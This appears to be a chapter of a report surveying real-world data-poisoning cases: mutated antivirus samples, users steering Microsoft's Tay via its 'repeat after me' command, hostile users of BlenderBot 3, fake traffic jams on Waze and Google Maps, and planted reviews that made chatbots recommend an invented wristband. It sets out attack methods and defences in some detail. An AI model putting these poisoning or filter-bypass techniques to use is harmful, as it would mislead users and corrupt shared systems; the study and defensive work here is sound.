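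The samples had equivalent text strings, 74 to 98 per cent similar code and identical compile timestamps. The researchers discovered that someone had produced them from one original file with metame, a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code. Some of the variants no longer ran, but antivirus companies still assigned them to the same malware family.

There is little evidence that this poisoned a model. The catalogue contributor keithmanville (2020) entered the case that December in *added VirusTotal case-study* and credited Christiaan Beek of McAfee. He wrote that the mutants had poisoned the dataset that "the ML model(s)" used to identify the family, but he named no model and gave no error rate before or after the upload. He also described the variants inconsistently, writing in one place that they would not always run and in another that most would not. MITRE's current entry has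 no references, dates the case only to 2020 and lists the actor as "Unknown". AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, contains the same account and also credits McAfee, so it is not independent confirmation.

It is unclear how the mutants would have affected a classifier. If most of them didn't run, a classifier trained on them might have learned to flag harmless junk code. But it might also have become better at recognising rewritten copies of the original ransomware, or hardly changed if its developers had removed near-duplicates before training. The companies may also have used signatures to assign the family name, without a trained model.

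The motive is unknown too. Somebody may have wanted to corrupt antivirus companies' training data, but a criminal checking which variants escaped detection, or a student trying out metame, could have left the same traces. McAfee's observation of the upload is credible evidence that someone flooded the platform, but the claim that this poisoned a classifier is an allegation.

### When the suspect is a partner

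Like the organisations in a cross-silo federation, antivirus companies know each other, benefit from pooling what they learn, and compete for the same customers. A hospital or bank that joins a federation may likewise have a reason to make a partner's system fail, and checking its identity when it joins will not reveal this.

Contracts can deter a partner only if the others can prove what it did. The antivirus companies had the altered files, and several of them met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare findings, but they could not establish who was responsible. The sender had used an anonymous route, and the companies' own sharing made the files harder to trace. Batchelder and Jia explained that companies pass files to aggregators, which pass them on to testers and back to other companies. Two of the junk files reached a collection that AV-Test, a testing laboratory, used to grade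 antivirus products in August 2013. In a federation, secure aggregation would likewise hide who had sent a harmful update.

Microsoft responded mainly by limiting the effect a shared file could have. Its software began recognising altered clean files and generating only content-specific signatures for them, with a stronger fingerprint in place of the weak checksum. These signatures are less likely to flag a legitimate program, but they also catch fewer new variants of malware. Microsoft also proposed that anyone who shares a sample should attest to where it came from, which would help against careless partners, though a dishonest one could lie.

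Batchelder told Reuters that the culprit's identity didn't really matter, because the whole industry had built its systems on trust and needed to fix that. AVG's experience partly supports him. Its former technology chief said the waves of bad samples stopped after the company installed special filters and improved its detection engine.

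## Microsoft's chatbot Tay and users who taught it abuse

The people who attacked Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in March 2016 posted screenshots of the results, whereas whoever altered the antivirus samples took care to stay anonymous.

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The chatbot imitated a 19-year-old American girl, and Microsoft hoped it would repeat the success of XiaoIce, a chatbot it already ran in China. According to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), Microsoft called Tay an experiment in "conversational understanding" and said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

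Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours between its first message and its last, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. That is about 100 a minute. DW's *A racist machine* quotes abusive ones that blamed Jews for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and called feminism a cancer. Tay signed off just after midnight, and on Thursday morning Microsoft started deleting the worst tweets.

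Microsoft gave inconsistent explanations. It first suggested that Tay had picked up the abuse from users, in a statement quoted by The Verge: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another statement that Thursday, reported in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it instead blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday Peter Lee, a corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post. He wrote that Microsoft had given Tay filters and tested it on a small group of users, but that a "coordinated attack" had exploited a "specific vulnerability". The Next Web (2016) pointed out that the company did not explain what the vulnerability was.

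### Repeating and learning

Tay's "repeat after me" command may explain its abusive tweets. If a user gave the command, Tay would send back whatever the user typed next. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, called this a poorly conceived piece of programming. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were users' words repeated in this way.

BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who first tried to provoke an anti-Semitic remark from Tay in ordinary conversation. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues, so the user used the repeat command to get the remark. Users also sent Tay a picture of Hitler, exploiting a function that circled a face in a picture and added a caption.

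Neither trick requires any learning. Repeating a user's words does not change a program's parameters, so the next person to ask it a question gets the same answer as before. The repeat command is closer to evasion than to poisoning, because it let users get around the replies that Microsoft had prepared for sensitive subjects.

But Tay also produced some offensive replies without the command. During an unremarkable conversation, one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". New America cites a denial of the Holocaust that Tay gave in answer to a plain question. Such replies could have come from several places, and only one of them would mean that users had poisoned the model:

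| Possible source of an abusive reply | Evidence | Would it be poisoning by users? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own words, through the repeat or caption function | Many published exchanges | No |
| Earlier messages from the same user | Microsoft promised that replies would become more personalised | Not unless they affected other people's conversations |
| Material that Microsoft used before the launch | Microsoft said it had used filtered public data | No |
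| Things that other users had taught Tay since the launch | Microsoft's first statement, but no published logs or tests | Yes |

Microsoft's promise that Tay would get smarter is weak evidence for the last row. Snopes' *the saga of twitter bot tay* (2016) reproduces Tay's official description, in which Microsoft said that chatting would make the experience "more personalized for you". Walker quotes one of Tay's developers, who explained "smarter" in terms of how the bot spoke to the user. A chatbot could adapt to each user by keeping notes on them, without changing the model that everyone shared.

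Tay's replies are inconclusive. The Verge found that Tay had both praised and insulted the transgender athlete Caitlyn Jenner, and no one had asked it to repeat either phrase. If users had pushed the shared model in one direction, its replies should have leaned that way. The mixture looks more like the output of a program that recombined fragments of text from many sources, though some of those fragments may have come from hostile users.

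BuzzFeed News claimed that Tay had learned from the abuse, but the examples it described all involved the repeat and caption functions. A 2019 IEEE Spectrum article, archived by the AI Incident Database, also claims that Tay absorbed some of the language. Microsoft has not published Tay's logs or its answers to the same questions before and after the attack, so it is unknown how much the model changed.

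This weakens one of the most familiar examples of poisoning, which Hershkovitz lists among his real-world cases. Microsoft confirmed the attack but did not mention learning in its later statements, and the best-documented abuse did not depend on learning. Tay is therefore only a plausible case of poisoning.

### Amusement, ideology and embarrassing Microsoft

Some of the attackers organised in public. According to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet jokes, someone posted about Tay on /pol/, the politics board of the forum 4chan, at about 2 pm Eastern time on launch day. The thread drew 315 replies, and users posted more than 15 screenshots of what they got Tay to write. BuzzFeed News reported that word also spread on 8chan, a similar forum.

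Users shared the screenshots as trophies, which is good evidence that amusement was a motive. The group's messages to Tay are also evidence of ideology, because many repeated the board's favourite themes, such as the slogan "Hitler did nothing wrong". It is harder to tell how many participants believed the slogans and how many just enjoyed making a corporate product repeat them. The same person could have had both motives, since people on the board routinely present extreme views as jokes.

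The evidence that the users wanted to embarrass Microsoft is weaker. The attack did embarrass the company, but that does not prove they intended it. In 2017 a Wikipedia editor who claimed to have taken part wrote on the *Talk:Tay (chatbot)* page that 4chan users had agreed to wreck the bot. Nobody can verify the claim, and the comment does not mention Microsoft.

Given these motives, the attackers had little reason to care whether Tay learned anything. A prankster needs only one reply offensive enough to share, whereas a spammer earns nothing unless the filter changes how it treats other people's mail. The attackers also did not need the money or technical skill that the Hotmail scheme allegedly required, because anyone with a Twitter account could type "repeat after me". Unlike the artists and activists who poison training data in protest, the 4chan users had no stated aims that a company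 could answer or negotiate over.

A company can't infer from one country how people will behave in another. BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan without seeing anything like what happened with Tay.

### How many users were hostile to BlenderBot 3

Nobody has published a count of Tay's hostile users, but there are measurements for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022 to study how chatbots could learn from the public. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) cited Tay as an example of the danger from hostile users. They planned to train their model in large, separate batches instead of during conversations. This gave them time to remove hostile material before each round of training, and between rounds one visitor's abuse could not alter the model that the next visitor used.

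There appears to be no documented case of a public chatbot in 2025 or 2026 updating its shared model directly from live conversations, but companies disclose too little about their training to rule it out. A company that stores conversations and trains on them later still has to deal with hostile ones. The BlenderBot figures are several years old and concern one American website, so they are better evidence of how hostile users can be measured than of how common such users are now.

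Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if the chatbot's safety classifier, a program that looks for offensive text, had flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages. By this rule, 60,128 conversations, or 26 per cent, were adversarial. They estimated that around 30 per cent of participants were adversarial.

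The rule for classing a conversation as adversarial is broad. Two flagged messages were enough in a conversation of average length, about 23 messages, and Xu and colleagues called the split relatively arbitrary. They also paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of messages, with three voting on each. The crowdworkers found 10.3 per cent of users' messages inappropriate overall, and 23 per cent of those in adversarial conversations. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) had reported a similar result in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using an earlier sample in which 31 per cent of users' messages were poor and 42 per cent of the poor ones were rude or inappropriate, or 13 per cent of all messages.

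Users were much more hostile to Meta's chatbot after its launch drew press coverage than before, when Meta tested it on people who came through a small advertising campaign. After the coverage, many conversations turned to divisive politics, Facebook, Meta and its chief executive. This is consistent with a wish to embarrass the company, but some users may simply have been curious about what Meta's own chatbot would write about its chief executive.

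Users can be rude to a chatbot without poisoning it. False feedback would corrupt later training more directly, and visitors could also mark each reply with a thumbs up or down. Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check a sample of these marks. In adversarial conversations, the crowdworkers approved of 81 per cent of the replies that users had liked and 77 per cent of those left unmarked. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 92 and 85 per cent. A thumbs up from a hostile conversation was therefore less informative, but the researchers concluded that much of the feedback there was still genuine.

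### How much filtering helped

Ju and colleagues tested ways to detect trolls, their term for users who label things falsely. They trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using 200 labelled messages, about ten from each simulated user. When half the users were trolls who reversed 80 per cent of their labels, the classifier's error rate rose from 4 to 31 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

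The most successful defence used each user's whole record. The researchers divided the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. A single disagreement between user and model may be the model's mistake, but a user who disagrees on eight messages out of ten is probably a troll. The researchers discarded everything from users who disagreed too often, and only the disputed messages from the rest.

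| Error rate of the classifier | All users honest | Half are trolls who reverse labels | Half are "gaslight trolls" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages only | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users and messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove exactly the false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The last row is a theoretical best case, because it requires knowing which labels are false. The combined defence came fairly close to it against ordinary trolls, but also removed a lot of good data. It found 83 per cent of the false labels, and only 54 per cent of what it removed was false. It also needs a record of which user supplied which label, which secure aggregation would hide. Like a cap on each account's reports, it fails against an attacker with enough accounts.

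Gaslight trolls submit only abusive messages, word them to be hard for a classifier to detect, and label them all as safe. Ju and colleagues considered such trolls realistic, but none of the methods they tried against them worked better than doing nothing, and most made the classifier worse. They suggest this is partly because the training data contained no similar messages with correct labels to compare with the false ones. A chatbot trained to imitate its users has the same problem, because it receives their messages without labels and would learn to imitate the abusive ones too.

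Filtering made less difference on Meta's real data. Xu and colleagues used 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts whether people would consider a reply good. It was right 80.7 per cent of the time without filtering and 82.0 per cent after they removed users whose ratings looked unreliable. A reward model trained on about a quarter as many judgements, 22,928 from paid crowdworkers, reached 88.8 per cent.

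The researchers also tested something close to what people assume happened to Tay. They trained a small version of BlenderBot to imitate all the users' messages, including the hostile ones. The share of its replies that the reward model rated as good fell modestly, from 83 to 79 per cent, and some of that decline may only reflect the difference between how people write to a chatbot and how a chatbot should reply.

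For the full-sized successor, BlenderBot 3x, the researchers trained on the chatbot's own past replies instead, using the reward model and an improved safety classifier to sort good replies from bad. They also dropped the good replies from any user whose conversations contained unsafe messages. Crowdworkers rated 94.4 per cent of the new model's replies as good, up from 85.3 per cent, and the share rated inappropriate fell from 1.3 to 0.4 per cent. Meta had improved the chatbot with data from a crowd that included many hostile users. However, the researchers did not report results for a full model trained without the user filter, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from excluding those users.

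## False traffic reports from phones to Waze and Google Maps

Unlike Meta, which could take months to sort through BlenderBot's conversations before training on them, a navigation service has only minutes to check traffic reports, because drivers want to hear about a jam while they can still avoid it.

Google Maps and Waze get their traffic data from drivers. When people navigate with Google Maps, Google combines their location data to estimate how fast traffic is moving on each road. It has done this since at least 2009, when Dark Reading's *Google Taps Mobile Phones For Traffic Data* reported that Google was merging the speeds of thousands of phones into a live picture of traffic. Waze, an Israeli app that Google bought in 2013, also collects phones' positions. Its users can also report accidents, closed roads and police cars, and other drivers can confirm a report or mark it as "not there".

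Of the publicly recorded attacks, those on these services most closely resemble an attack by federated clients. The operator doesn't control the phones, almost anyone with a phone can join, and the server has no reliable way to check what the phones send. A phone that falsely reports moving slowly along a motorway resembles the client that claimed to hold 800 examples. But a phone sends its position instead of a model update, and the company can examine each phone's data, which secure aggregation would prevent.

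### The fake jam at the Technion

In the summer of 2013, Nimrod Partush, a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, joked with Professor Eran Yahav about getting to Tel Aviv faster. According to NoCamels' *Technion Students Carry Out Successful Traffic Jam Cyber Attack on Waze* (2014), he suggested that if Waze reported a jam on the Coastal Highway, it would send other drivers to Route 4 and leave the highway clear for the two of them. They later gave the problem to two undergraduates, Shir Yadid and Meital Ben Sinai.

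*Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, 2015) describes how the students ran copies of Waze on a 16-core computer, using free software that imitates a phone, and gave each copy false positions on the campus roads. Waze did not check the email addresses the fake drivers registered with.

The first attempts failed. Stationary cars produced no jam, perhaps because Waze classified them as users who had opened the app but not yet set off. Cars that gradually slowed down also had no effect, and the researchers concluded that Waze treated slow driving as normal on a campus. They then had the cars drive at 70 km/h for 20 minutes before slowing to 8 and finally 2 km/h. This time 15 cars were enough to make Waze show a jam and replace its recommended three-minute route with a four-minute detour. The jam remained for about 20 minutes after the cars stopped.

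Press reports made the attack sound bigger. *Israeli Students Hack GPS App Waze to Create Fake Traffic Jam* (Ghermezian) described thousands of fake users, and *Technion students find way to hack Waze, create fake traffic jams* (Gravé-Lazi) said the jam lasted for hours and rerouted motorists. The published script drove the cars slowly for 40 minutes, so a single run could have produced a jam of about an hour. The paper gives no count of real drivers who took the detour.

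The students demonstrated the attack on a live system as coursework. Their supervisors told Waze how it worked. A vice president replied that the company was looking into prevention, according to Hayadan's *Female students at the Technion carried out a cyber attack on "Waze"*.

### Residents who wanted their streets back

By 2014, drivers avoiding a Los Angeles freeway were filling the residential streets beside it, and the gossip site TMZ claimed that residents were sending Waze false reports to keep the drivers away. LAist, in *Waze Says It's Impossible For Those Westsider Jerks To Make False Traffic Reports*, found no record of the neighbourhood meetings that TMZ had described. Rogers (2014), in *People finding their 'waze' to once-hidden streets*, interviewed angry residents for the Associated Press. Most said they had heard of someone filing false reports, but none admitted to it. The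 Los Angeles story is therefore hearsay, and any false reports that residents did send failed to keep the traffic away.

Better evidence comes from Takoma Park, Maryland, where Timothy Connor admitted in 2016 to sending Waze false reports. A road repair had sent several hundred extra cars an hour down his street, according to the Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again*. *Waze vs. Residential Neighborhoods* (Brasuell, 2016) recounts that Connor reported a wreck, a speed trap or some other blockage every rush hour. "It didn't do much", he told the Washington Post, in a story that the NZ Herald reprinted, and within two weeks his reports no longer appeared on the map. This was a real attack, though the only evidence is the word of Connor himself, who had little reason to invent a failure.

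*Waze Data Poisoning* (Schneier, 2016), a post on Schneier's security blog, quotes the company's explanation of why the residents' campaigns fail. Waze's spokeswoman, Julie Mossler, said that the next ten drivers to pass a fake accident would report that it wasn't there, and that the company suspends users it suspects of tampering with the map. One of Schneier's readers objected that if Waze sends drivers around a false blockage, nobody will be there to contradict it.

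The Technion experiments suggest a simpler reason for Connor's failure. Reports of obstacles, and even of traffic jams, did not change the routes that Waze recommended; they only put a warning on the map. Connor could at most have deterred drivers who noticed the warning. The reader's objection might apply to reports of closed roads, but Ben Sinai and colleagues did not test these because false reports might have harmed real users.

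Drivers and police also have an interest in false reports. An Australian study of genuine police alerts, described in Digital Trends' *Google's Waze app is being misused by speeding drivers*, found that the share of drivers who were speeding fell from 62 to 12 per cent where Waze showed an alert. A false alert might slow traffic just as well without an officer. According to AutoSpies' *New Hampshire Police Begin Spamming Waze With False Police Reports*, the police in Alexandria, New Hampshire, posted a screenshot showing more than ten speed traps along one road, but it is unclear who had reported them. Some drivers instead falsely report that police are absent. In May 2026, a South African driver posted a video of himself marking traffic police as "not there" while driving past them, according to Briefly News' *Sorry Not Sorry* (2026).

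### A thousand cars on one server

In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) greatly reduced the computing power needed to fake Waze drivers. A laptop could imitate only about ten phones at once, so they worked out what the Waze app sends to its server and wrote a short program that sent the same messages. One modest server could then simulate 1,000 cars using 2 per cent of its processor. A simple script could register 1,000 accounts in a day.

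One night the researchers drove all 1,000 cars at 15 mph along a secluded highway in Texas. Waze showed a jam after five minutes and kept it on the map until the test ended an hour later, although all the cars used the same internet address.

On an empty road, one fake slow car was enough to create a false traffic jam on Waze. The jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if no real car came by. The attack also worked on 18 other roads in five US states and British Columbia. The false jams did not spread to Google Maps, but false accident reports appeared there within about two minutes.

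These experiments were also demonstrations on a live system, but the researchers kept real drivers out of them by working in the early hours, on roads with no other Waze users for miles, and stopping if one approached. Their results are therefore strong evidence of how the attacks work on empty roads. To study busier roads, they had to simulate honest drivers.

Their proposed defence relies on the fact that a scripted car can never be near a real one. Waze would occasionally have one phone broadcast a random code as the name of a Wi-Fi network, and have another phone nearby send the code back. In tests between two cars at about 65 mph, this worked 98 per cent of the time within 80 metres and less than 10 per cent of the time beyond 140 metres. Over months, the server would build a network linking accounts whose phones had exchanged codes. Honest drivers would have many links to each other,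 while fake ones would be linked only among themselves and to any real phones the attacker carried. An algorithm could then start from trusted points, such as the Wi-Fi in a known café, and give low scores to accounts that were hard to reach from there through the links.

The researchers tested this defence only in a simulation, with 10,000 honest users and 1,000 fake ones. If the attacker had one real phone, a randomly chosen fake user scored lower than a randomly chosen honest one more than 98 per cent of the time. To reduce this to chance, the attacker needed at least 500 real phones and had to take them out to meet other drivers. The defence worked less well against small groups. The figure fell to 90 per cent with 20 fake users, which is more than enough to fake a jam on a quiet road. Waze would also have to keep a record of which users had been near each other.

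Wang and colleagues informed Google. In April 2016 Waze released a version that sent positions only while the user was driving and hid the beginning and end of each trip. This addressed a separate weakness the researchers had found by making individual users harder to follow, but it did not stop fake cars from reporting false speeds.

### Ninety-nine real phones in a handcart

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert used real phones, which the Wi-Fi test might not have caught. He told Android Authority (*One year, 99 phones*, 2020) that he got the idea at a May Day demonstration, when Google Maps showed a huge jam on a street full of people but no cars. He spent more than a year gathering 99 Android phones, each with its own SIM card and Google account. Friends lent him some, and he rented the rest for a day.

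Weckert pulled the phones through Berlin in a small red handcart in the summer of 2019, according to The Next Web's *Artist fakes Google Maps traffic jam with 99 phones*, and published a video the following February, for the 15th birthday of Google Maps. Street Art Utopia's *99 Smartphones On A Wagon Creates ‘Traffic Jams’ on Google Maps* (2022) explains that he wanted people to think about how much of a city they give to cars and about the data they rely on. In *Google Maps Hacks*, an essay on Weckert's website, Ahlert (2020) asks whether such maps also exercise power over people's behaviour. Unlike Connor, Weckert wanted publicity rather than an emptier street.

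The streets on the map turned from green to red, but the effect was slow to appear and easy to disrupt. Deseret News, citing WIRED, wrote that the jam appeared after about an hour. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* summarises an interview in which Weckert explained that the cart had to keep moving, often up and down the same street. If he stopped, nothing happened, as with the stationary cars at the Technion. When a single car using Google Maps drove past at normal speed, the jam disappeared.

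9to5Google at first warned that the video might be fake. A Google Maps engineer then posted that he believed the trick was possible, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). Google responded that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some countries but hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon". Others later repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones. This makes the trick a credible demonstration on a live system, even though Weckert was neither a researcher nor a journalist. Nobody has shown that it diverted any drivers.

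### Busy roads and empty ones

Connor failed partly because he sent reports instead of positions, which the researchers had sent successfully. Data from many honest drivers also contradicted his reports. One afternoon he counted a car every two seconds, and any phone running Waze in those cars was sending the server data that showed the road was open.

Wang and colleagues worked out roughly how Waze weighed conflicting speeds. They sent groups of slow and fast cars past the same spot and compared the speed that Waze displayed with several possible formulas. A plain average did not fit, but this did:

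$$S = \frac{S_{\text{maj}} \cdot N_{\text{maj}} + S_{\text{avg}} \cdot N_{\text{min}}}{N_{\text{maj}} + N_{\text{min}}}$$

Here S is the displayed speed, N is the number of cars in the larger (maj) or smaller (min) group, and S with the subscript "avg" is the plain average of all the cars. The formula in effect replaces the speed of each car in the minority with the overall average, which pulls the result towards the majority. On a highway with a limit of 65 mph, Waze showed a jam when the result fell below 40 mph. The rows below apply the formula to such a highway:

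| Fake cars at 10 mph | Honest cars at 65 mph | Plain average | Speed by the formula | Does Waze show a jam? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | Yes |
| 1 | 10 | 60.0 | 64.5 | No |
| 9 | 10 | 38.9 | 52.7 | No |
| 11 | 10 | 36.2 | 22.5 | Yes |

Nine fake cars would have been enough to produce a jam with a plain average, but the formula favors the larger group, so the attacker needs eleven to outnumber the honest cars. One fake car is therefore enough on an empty road, while on a busy road the attacker needs more fake cars than there are honest Waze users passing at the time.

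Once a false jam appears on Waze, outnumbering the honest drivers may become easier because Waze sends some of them elsewhere. In one test, three slow cars kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes, even though two fast cars drove through every ten minutes. However, Waze removed a jam within two to five minutes after the speed returned to normal.

Google Maps evidently used a different method, since under this formula the 99 slow phones would have easily outweighed the car that passed Weckert. Google hasn't explained why they didn't. One plausible reason is that a single fast car is good evidence that a road is clear, however many slow phones are on it, because the slow phones may belong to pedestrians.

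Just as a traffic app gets few honest reports from empty roads, a federated model may handle some inputs that few honest clients have data about. A small group of malicious clients could have a large influence on how the model treats those inputs, although each real client could cost an attacker far more than a scripted car.

### Live estimates and trained models

Each false jam corrupted an estimate of current traffic, which the services soon replaced with a newer one. None has been shown to have made a lasting change to a trained model, which a malicious federated update could do.

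TimesLIVE's *Ever wondered how Google Maps predicts traffic on your route* (2020) reported that Google combines live data with a database of past traffic on each road to make its predictions. A false jam could in principle enter that database, but one jam would probably make little difference. Suppose that Google predicted the speed on a street at noon on Mondays by averaging the past 52 Mondays. If the true speed was always 30 mph and Weckert's cart reduced it to 10 mph once, the prediction would fall to 29.6 mph. To change the prediction substantially, an attacker would have to repeat the false jam on many Mondays.

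Google's predictions rely more on historical data where there are few live signals, according to its developer documentation. A brief false jam might therefore affect predictions less on a quiet road, but false data in the historical record would last longer because few honest drivers would be there to dilute it.

The Technion experiment came closest to changing what a service had learned. In their slides, Ben Sinai and colleagues joked that they had "taught" Waze that one can drive at 70 km/h on campus. They inferred this because the jam appeared only after they had added the fast driving. But Waze may have compared the slow cars with speeds from a few minutes earlier, without storing a new normal speed for the road. Wang and colleagues found that the threshold for a jam closely followed the speed limit, and their slow cars needed no fast driving beforehand. The students could have tested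 for a lasting change by returning a few days later and checking whether Waze reported a jam when cars drove at ordinary campus speeds.

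## Companies that plant content to make chatbots recommend products

Some companies now publish false product reviews for chatbots to find, because many customers ask a chatbot what to buy. These reviews can stay online for years, whereas a false jam on Waze disappears soon after cars drive past at normal speed. Marketers call the work of getting chatbots to recommend a product generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation (SEO), the older business of getting a website to the top of a search engine's results. Some GEO involves publishing accurate information in a form that chatbots can easily use. GEO that uses deceptive content is retrieval poisoning with sales as the motive.

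### The wristband that did not exist

Each year on 15 March, World Consumer Rights Day, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV exposes companies that cheat consumers. In 2026 one of its subjects was GEO. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”*, a repost of CCTV's account, describes an industry insider's demonstration of the method for reporters. He bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimisation System on a shopping site and entered the details of an invented smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". The program wrote more than ten articles, with invented customer feedback and a score that ranked the wristband first in its industry. It then posted two of them on accounts he had prepared.

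CCTV's account gives no price for the program. The blogger aritang, who cites CCTV, puts it at 39.9 yuan, or about 5 dollars.

News reports differ on whether the trick took hours or days, because the demonstration had two stages:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Articles posted | 2 | Another 11: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review" |
| Time | Two hours | Three days |
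| Question | What is the Apollo-9 like? | Which smart health wristband do you recommend? |
| Result | One chatbot repeated the invented features and suggested who should buy it | Two chatbots recommended it near the top of their lists |

In *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, Cheng (2026) merged the stages and wrote that two chatbots recommended the wristband within hours. According to CCTV, two hours were enough only to mislead a customer who already knew the product's name. The second result, the recommendation, would be worth far more to a seller because it reached customers who had never heard of the product.

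CCTV did not name the chatbots, and its account does not give the number of chatbots the insider asked or how often he asked them. These numbers matter because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. A later Chinese industry standard, described in Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, requires vendors to run a question at least 30 times before reporting how often a brand appears. If the insider asked ten chatbots once each, and each recommended the Apollo-9 in a fifth of its answers, he could expect to find two recommendations, but four in five customers who asked once would not see the wristband.

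Cheng reported that ByteDance, which makes the chatbot Doubao, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, both played down the effect on their products. But World Journal's *315晚會打假／AI大模型遭「投毒」 付費洗腦成灰色產業鏈* attributes similar replies to the chatbots themselves, including one in which DeepSeek described itself as an AI model. So some journalists may have asked the chatbots instead of the companies, in which case the replies are not evidence of how reliable the chatbots are.

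Other people got similar results. A February 2026 newspaper article, *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机*, describes a reporter who invented a smart cup with a brand name that sounds like "all fake" in Chinese. Within hours, several chatbots recommended it and added a made-up price. According to aritang, a video creator also fooled chatbots with another invented product the day after CCTV's broadcast. All of these cases, including the wristband, were demonstrations on live systems rather than attempts to sell a product.

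### How a planted page becomes an answer

A chatbot that searches the web produces an answer in roughly four steps:

1. A customer asks for a good health wristband.
2. The chatbot's software turns the question into search queries and looks them up in an index, which is a stored collection of web pages.
3. The software ranks the matching pages and copies passages from the best ones into the text that the model will read along with the question.
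4. The model writes an answer based on those passages, often with links to the pages.

The planted pages enter at the second step, and none of the steps changes the model's parameters. In CCTV's first stage, the chatbot's source was an article the insider had posted that morning, and two hours would have been far too short to train a new model on it.

Planting many pages works better than planting one because pages that agree seem to confirm each other. Caixin Global cites Li Chaozhuo, a professor of cybersecurity, as saying that a model cannot reliably tell whether agreement between websites reflects a real consensus. Antivirus companies had the same problem when several of them copied one false verdict. The insider told CCTV that planted articles should be numerous and written from different angles so that they appear to support each other.

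Eleven planted articles could influence a chatbot's answers even in a market full of real wristbands. Suppose an index contains 100 genuine reviews, two for each of 50 real wristbands, and 11 planted articles that all favour the Apollo-9. A model that recommended the product with the most support would choose the Apollo-9, although the planted articles made up only about a tenth of the total. Real chatbots also weigh the reputation of each site, and their makers have not published exactly how.

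Some incident records describe the case as a different kind of attack. For example, OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China*, an AI-generated entry in a public database, claims that marketing firms poisoned training data. Caixin Global mentions research by the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to skew a model's outputs, but those documents were in the training data. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at a Chinese government research institute, warned against putting training-data poisoning and retrieval poisoning "in the same basket". He compared retrieval poisoning to giving the chatbot a doctored reference room.

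The planted articles could still end up in the training data of a later model. Lian calls the long-term danger "synthetic consensus", in which chatbots retrieve AI-written pages, new pages repeat the chatbots' answers, and later models train on both. Many sources then appear to agree, but they are all copies of one. Nobody has shown that this happened with the Apollo-9.

The chatbots' answers after the broadcast also point to retrieval. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* reported that some users still got recommendations for the wristband a day later, but that most chatbots then began to describe it as fake. According to aritang, this was because the chatbots were finding news reports about the hoax, which by then outnumbered the planted articles, not because they had learned to detect the deception. The companies may also have corrected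 some answers by hand.

### When one page is enough

Around the same time, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried the method on American products, as he told Pierre-Louis in the interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, in which he invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and the AI answers in Google Search were repeating his ranking. According to Futurism, the trick exploited the way chatbots search the web for answers missing from their training data.

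Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that hardly anyone had ever searched for Germain's topic, so his page had almost no competition. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* calls such gaps "data voids". Similarly, a single fake car could produce a traffic jam on Waze if the road was empty.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to displace Germain's page by publishing a rival ranking with herself in first place, but the chatbot she tested still named Germain. He suspected this was because his BBC article about the hoax and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article made clear that it was false. News coverage may therefore have strengthened his hoax, whereas it led chatbots to reject the Apollo-9.

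A test in October 2026 also had mixed results. Southern (2026) reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but posts on other topics mostly had no effect. An advertiser in a crowded market should therefore expect less success than Germain had with hot dogs.

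### The paying trade

CCTV's reporters also spoke to companies that sell GEO. A manager named Wang said his firm had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any platform. He said the firm had to keep posting new articles because the chatbots changed every week.

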